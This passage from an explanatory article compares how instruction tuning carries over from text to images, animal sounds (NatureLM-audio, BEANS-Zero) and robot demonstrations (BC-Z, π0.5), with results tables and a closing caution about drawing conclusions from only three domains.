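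By that point, the projector needed little further training. Xu and colleagues varied which parts of the system they tuned on the 187 tasks.

| Parts tuned | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 936.3 |
| Projector only | 52.4 | 1,107.3 |
| Language model only | 69.2 | 1,495.5 |
| Both | 69.8 | 1,537.8 |

The projector had already learned from captions to produce vectors that the language model could learn to use, so training on the labelled tasks mainly taught the language model to use those vectors.

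Recordings rarely come with an equally useful description, since a transcript leaves out tone of voice and background noise. Labelled tasks such as those in Audio-FLAN must therefore teach an audio model more of the connection between sound and words.

### Many animal recordings with few kinds of label

Volunteers have uploaded huge numbers of animal recordings to sites such as Xeno-canto, usually with the species name and sometimes with notes. Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2024) used these archives to train *NatureLM-audio*, an audio-language model, at the Earth Species Project. About 13,200 of their 22,100 hours of training data come from animal sound collections, including over 10,400 from Xeno-canto.

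The labels on the animal recordings supported only a few tasks, such as identifying a species, telling a call from a song, and recognising a young bird. The paper describes about six tasks on animal sounds and nine on other audio. Robinson and colleagues chose some of the tasks on other audio to teach skills that the animal labels didn't cover. To teach counting, they mixed up to four human voices, played them at between a quarter and four times normal speed, and added silences to make them more like animal calls. They also mixed musical notes and asked the model how many instruments were playing. As with Audio-FLAN's artificial mixtures, the answers required no new labelling. Speech and music make up 5% of the hours of audio but almost a quarter of the examples.

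The BEANS-Zero benchmark includes animals left out of training at three levels: species, genus and family. A genus is a group of closely related species, and a family contains one or more genera. The reference model in the last column was trained on these animals.

| What was new | Guessing | Common name | Scientific name | Full classification | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species | 0.5% | 18.1% | 23.8% | 34.3% | 68.7% |
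| The genus | 1.0% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 14.8% | 68.8% |
| The family | 2.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 30.8% | 54.5% |

The model did best when it gave the animal's full classification, from phylum down to species. This helps because related animals share most of the words. A model that recognises an unfamiliar call as a frog's can get the first few words right, which puts its answer closer to the correct one than to a bird. This also helps explain why new families seem easier than new genera. The held-out families include porpoises, pigs and beavers as well as birds and frogs, so identifying the broad type of animal eliminates many of the options.

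By FLAN's standard, identifying a new species is a familiar task with a new answer. The only BEANS-Zero task that Robinson and colleagues count as completely unseen is deciding whether a recording contains one zebra finch or several. NatureLM-audio scored 65.5% on it, compared with 50% for guessing. In a shorter training run, the version trained with speech and music scored 67.7%, while the version trained without them always answered "more than one" and scored 50%. The extra data did not help with new species (32.2% accuracy with it, 35.4% without) or new families (23.9% with it, 33.0% without).

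Counting finches is also close to counting human speakers, so the result is good evidence that a skill can transfer between kinds of sound, but weaker evidence of transfer to a new kind of task. The result was also less reliable than it first appeared, because it weakened in a successor model with the same design and more training data. Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested both models in *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, and the original scored 65.8% on the finches while the successor scored 50.1%.

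Instruction tuning also made NatureLM-audio less flexible. In *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) found that the model could give an animal's common name or its scientific name but did much worse when asked for both. They averaged its weights with those of the original language model, which restored much of its ability to follow such requests and more than tripled its accuracy on unseen species. Weakening SALMONN's audio training similarly improved its ability to follow new instructions.

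The most recent work adds the missing tasks directly. Plachouras and colleagues built 44 million training examples from 6.5 million clips, using field notes, acoustic measurements and artificial mixtures. They trained a separate model for each of four groups of tasks. Accuracy at recognising behaviour rose from 33.7% to 87.1%. When given sample recordings of species absent from training, the model matched new calls to them correctly 65% of the time, up from 27%. The average error in counting species did not fall. Most of these tests resemble the new training tasks, so the results show that more kinds of label help with those tasks, but not how much training on more tasks would help with others.

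### Robot tasks and physical demonstrations

For robots, a training example is a record of camera images and arm movements as a person guides the robot through a task. Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) chose 100 tasks in advance for *BC-Z*, covering nine skills such as pushing, wiping and picking things up. Seven operators used virtual-reality controllers to guide 12 robots through 25,877 demonstrations, which took 125 hours of robot time. That averages about 17 seconds per demonstration and 75 minutes per task. In over half of the demonstrations, the robot tried the task itself and the operator took over when it made a mistake.

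The researchers held out 29 tasks and report an average success rate of 44% on 24 of them. If the robot always failed at the other five, the average over all 29 would be 36%. In 25 of the held-out tasks, the robot had to use objects from two sets that had never appeared together in training. It had already practised the skills and handled the objects, so only the combinations were new.

Even the four held-out tasks that did not mix the two sets were difficult. Jang and colleagues also trained robots on each of these tasks alone, with over 300 demonstrations, and these robots never succeeded. The robot trained on many tasks must have learned something about moving its arm that 300 demonstrations of one task did not teach.

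A later experiment separates the effect of breadth from that of the amount of data. *π0.5* (2025) describes a household robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The developers trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, with the same number of distinct examples for each version. Performance in new homes rose steadily with the number of locations, and the best version did about as well as a model that had trained in the test homes.

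*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) varied the number of simulated tasks while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. Each task was a sequence of instructions. Robots succeeded more often on a new sequence when more of its pairs of instructions had occurred together in training, especially when there were 12 or fewer training tasks. The number of tasks therefore matters partly because more tasks cover more of these pairs.

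The kind of variety in the training data matters too. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares training on up to 16 scenes with one object against training on up to eight objects with one scene each. Training worked best when it varied whatever would be new in the test, although adding objects helped more overall than adding scenes.

Success rates have risen since BC-Z. *π0.7* (2026) reports success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of a task with a robot. Its developers acknowledge that the size and variety of the training set make it hard to tell which tasks are truly unseen.

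Some developers now collect demonstrations on a far larger scale. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used over 100,000 hours of recorded movements, about 800 times as much as BC-Z. Software wrote the training prompts by describing how each scene changed, a method close to the one Shen and colleagues used for pictures. Performance in unfamiliar environments improved with more data and larger models, but the model still needed a second stage of training to follow ordinary commands.

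### Price, number of tasks and prior knowledge

| | Images | Animal sounds | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more labelled example | Often available in a public dataset | Species names are free from volunteers, but other labels may need a specialist | About 17 seconds of robot time and an operator |
| Named training tasks | 187 in Vision-Flan | About 15 in NatureLM-audio, six of them on animals | 100 in BC-Z, from nine skills |
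| What a text model already knows | What most pictured things are, with captions to link words to pictures | Species names and how species are related, but little about recognising their sounds | What a command means, but not how to move an arm |
| Main result on unseen tasks | Gains on all nine tests in MultiInstruct | 66% on one counting task, where guessing gives 50% | 44% on 24 new combinations |

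FLAN's approach seems to have carried over best to images, partly to robots and least to animal sounds. This order doesn't follow the cost of examples, since robot demonstrations cost the most. Their cost limits how many a team can collect, but a well-chosen set can still prepare a robot for new combinations.

The number of named tasks fits the order only because of how the researchers counted them. BC-Z's 100 tasks use nine skills, and NatureLM-audio's 15 tasks are arguably more varied.

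The best predictor is probably how much a text model has already learned about the domain, provided that pretraining has linked this knowledge to the images, sounds or movements. This factor also fits the differences within each domain, which the other two factors don't explain. The image model could turn outlines into landscapes but couldn't make depth maps. NatureLM-audio could place an unfamiliar animal among its relatives, but its ability to count finches depended on training with human voices and musical notes. BC-Z could interpret a new combination of familiar words, but its training had included all the movements.

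Three cases are a very weak basis for choosing among three explanations. A factor with no influence would still match the order of the three domains by chance one time in six. With three such factors, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. The factors also tend to occur together, because a domain with plenty of captions usually has plenty of labelled datasets. A better test would stay within one domain and tune two models on the same image tasks, one pretrained on pictures with captions and the other on the same pictures without captions.
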